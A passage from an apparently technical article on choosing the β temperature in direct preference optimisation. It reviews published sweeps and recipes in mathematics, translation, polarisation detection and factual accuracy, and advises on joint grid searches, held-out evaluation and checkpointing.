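| 0.30 | 0.8162 | 102 | 155 | 257 | 0.8132 |
| 0.35 | 0.8079 | 107 | 157 | 264 | 0.8079 |
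| 0.40 | 0.8071 | 101 | 162 | 263 | 0.8093 |
| 0.45 | 0.8142 | 98 | 155 | 253 | 0.8163 |
| 0.50 | 0.8065 | 101 | 157 | 258 | 0.8126 |

In Gupta and colleagues' table, three settings of β (0.35, 0.40 and 0.50) score below the baseline of 0.8097, and the best score is 0.8162. Yet they write that every setting beat the baseline, with scores from 0.8065 to 0.8142. Four of the published scores also don't match the accuracy, precision and recall printed beside them. After recalculation, two settings fall below the baseline and the best β is 0.45 instead of 0.30.

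The error totals support the conclusion that β made little difference. They range from 253 to 264, and the sampling error on a single total is about 15. At every β, DPO produced fewer false alarms and more misses, as expected when most of the pairs correct false alarms. The short training may also explain why the scores varied little with β. Two epochs on 299 pairs is about 75 updates, and AdamW makes the first updates nearly the same size at every β.

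The number of epochs mattered far more. On an older set of 260 pairs, macro-F1 was 0.8012 after two epochs and 0.6508 after ten. Models trained on several smaller selections from the older set also scored below the baseline. These pairs were both out of date and unfiltered, so it isn't clear which fault lowered the scores.

### Mathematics with injected errors

In 2024, Xu and colleagues combined ordinary mistake pairs with artificial ones. Their models attempted about 9,000 problems five times each, which supplied pairs of right and wrong solutions. The models then introduced errors into single steps of their own correct solutions by changing a number, swapping two terms or deleting one. An edit typically changed about ten tokens. The loss also included the likelihood term described earlier.

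They used β = 0.4 for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and 0.5 for models about ten times larger, without reporting a sweep. The table shows the results for Qwen2 7B. MATH is a set of competition problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

| | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.2% | 43.9% |
| Supervised training on the chosen solutions | 59.1% | 31.1% |
| DPO with ordinary and injected errors | 59.9% | 47.5% |

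Supervised training on the same correct solutions achieved most of the gain in mathematics but badly damaged the model's programming ability. The main advantage of the preference method in this experiment was avoiding that damage. The larger models gained much less, at 1.0 and 1.4 points on MATH.

The type of injected error mattered less than one might expect. Training on ordinary pairs alone reached about 58% on MATH, as did training on injected errors alone. Combining the two still reached 59.7% when the prompt did not specify the type of error.

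Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the first error in each wrong solution. Their method reduced calculation errors, wrong substitutions and omitted terms, whereas ordinary DPO did not reduce the last two. Other errors, mostly misunderstandings of the problem, became more common after preference training. Part of this increase could come from counting only the first error, since a later misunderstanding is counted once the model stops making an earlier slip.

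### Error rates at different temperatures

The SemEval sweep covered only a fivefold range of β. *Antislop* (2025) tested a hundredfold range when training Gemma 3 12B to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases. At β = 1, writing quality fell by less than 1%, but the model suppressed only 74.7% of the banned items. At 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, quality fell markedly. The paper's own method, which is not ordinary DPO, suppressed 94.4% with almost no drop in quality, so the trade-off between suppressing banned items and preserving writing quality was partly due to DPO's loss function.

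DPO can also introduce factual errors when the pairs have little to do with facts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 3,000 general preference pairs and asked it 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

| | Confident wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
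| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% |
| β = 0.1 | 1,630 | 47.2% |
| β = 0.2 | 1,595 | 47.4% |

A larger β did less harm, but no setting improved accuracy. The small drop in confident errors at β = 0.2 may be noise, since another run at β = 0.1 with the same settings gave 1,641 confident errors instead of 1,630. Here too, longer training did more damage than any change in β. After ten epochs, there were 2,138 confident errors and accuracy was 42.9%.

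*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that β between 0.45 and 0.75 best balances quality with avoiding invented details in models that describe images. Its loss compares each chosen response with several rejected ones, so this range may not suit ordinary pairs.

DPO has also corrected a narrower set of errors in machine translation. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) used two models, including the one they meant to improve, to translate English articles into Slovene. They rejected translations that were in the wrong language, were truncated or had unwanted prefixes, and used an automatic quality score for subtler differences. Language and formatting errors fell from 12% to 0.8%. They chose between β = 0.1 and 0.2 by validation loss, which isn't comparable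 across values of β, so another setting might have done better.

### Temperatures in published recipes

Recent recipes for DPO and its close variants mostly use temperature values between 0.1 and 0.5. The table includes *DA-DPO* (2026), which reduces invented details in image descriptions, and the starting values recommended in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*.

| Recipe | Use | β | Learning rate |
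|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Mathematics, 7B and 8B models | 0.4 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gupta and colleagues | Polarisation, 12B model | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *DA-DPO* | Image descriptions | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* | Paraphrase detection | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3, general assistant | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
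| Thinking Machines | Starting point for any task | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

According to AWS documentation, Amazon's training service allows a narrower range of values, from 0.001 to 0.1, which would rule out the first four rows.

The SmolLM3 developers tried β values from 0.01 to 0.99, apparently with a DPO variant called APO-zero. A value of 0.1 worked best, and lower values left the model worse than before preference training. Hugging Face says that lower values keep the model close to the reference, and concludes that fitting the preferences matters more than staying close. But a low β usually lets a model move further from the reference, so those models had probably moved too far instead.

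Losses that average over tokens use larger values of β, because averaging shrinks the margin. Length also matters when the loss sums over tokens. A margin of 10 changes the odds between two one-token labels 22,000-fold, but over a 300-token rationale it requires a change of only about 3% per token. A β that works for bare labels may therefore not suit a model that explains its answers.

### Choosing β

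A published value is a reasonable place to start a search, but the developer still needs to run the search. Before sampling any pairs, the developer should set aside one group of labelled tasks for comparing settings and another for the final test. Gupta and colleagues ran their sweep on the test set, so their best score is probably a little too high.

β and the learning rate need a joint search, because each changes the best value of the other. A small grid might combine β at 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 with learning rates 5, 10 and 20 times below the one for supervised fine-tuning, which is the range Hugging Face recommends. The paraphrase study instead fixed β at 0.2, chose a learning rate, and then varied β at that rate. The smallest learning rate did best, so an even smaller one might have worked better and favoured a different β. If the best setting lies at the edge of the grid, the grid should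 grow in that direction. Each run should also save several checkpoints, since too many epochs can ruin a model at a sensible β.

The main measure is the error rate on held-out tasks, with separate counts of the errors that DPO corrected and those it introduced. If DPO corrects a tasks and breaks b others, the net gain is a − b, with a standard error of roughly √(a + b). On Gupta and colleagues' development set, a was at least 16 and b at least 13. The net gain of 3 therefore has a standard error of at least 5.4, so it does not show that accuracy improved. A separate set of unrelated tasks should reveal damage like the drop in programming performance in Xu and colleagues' supervised model.

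KL divergence, measured on the policy's own outputs, shows how far each run has moved the policy. The developer should also track how many held-out pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly now have Δ ≥ c, and how many correct rankings have reversed. Standard logs omit these counts. Thinking Machines' and Hugging Face's software report the accuracy of the implicit reward instead. In the guide's sample log, the average rewards of the chosen and rejected responses differ by 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, as if the software had multiplied by β = 0.1 twice. Comparing such margins across values of β would be misleading.

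Several settings will often have error rates too close to tell apart. The safest choice is then the one with the fewest new errors and the smallest divergence, after repeating the runs with another random seed. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), which tests 13 values of β on small sets of logic questions, reports that changing the seed could reverse the sign of the result for Mistral 7B at β = 0.009 and 0.015.

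If the error rate barely changes across the grid, a finer search over β is unlikely to help, and the developer's time is better spent checking the labels and the balance between types of error. The developer can then sample new outputs from the best checkpoint, build new pairs from the remaining mistakes, and run another round with that checkpoint as the reference model.
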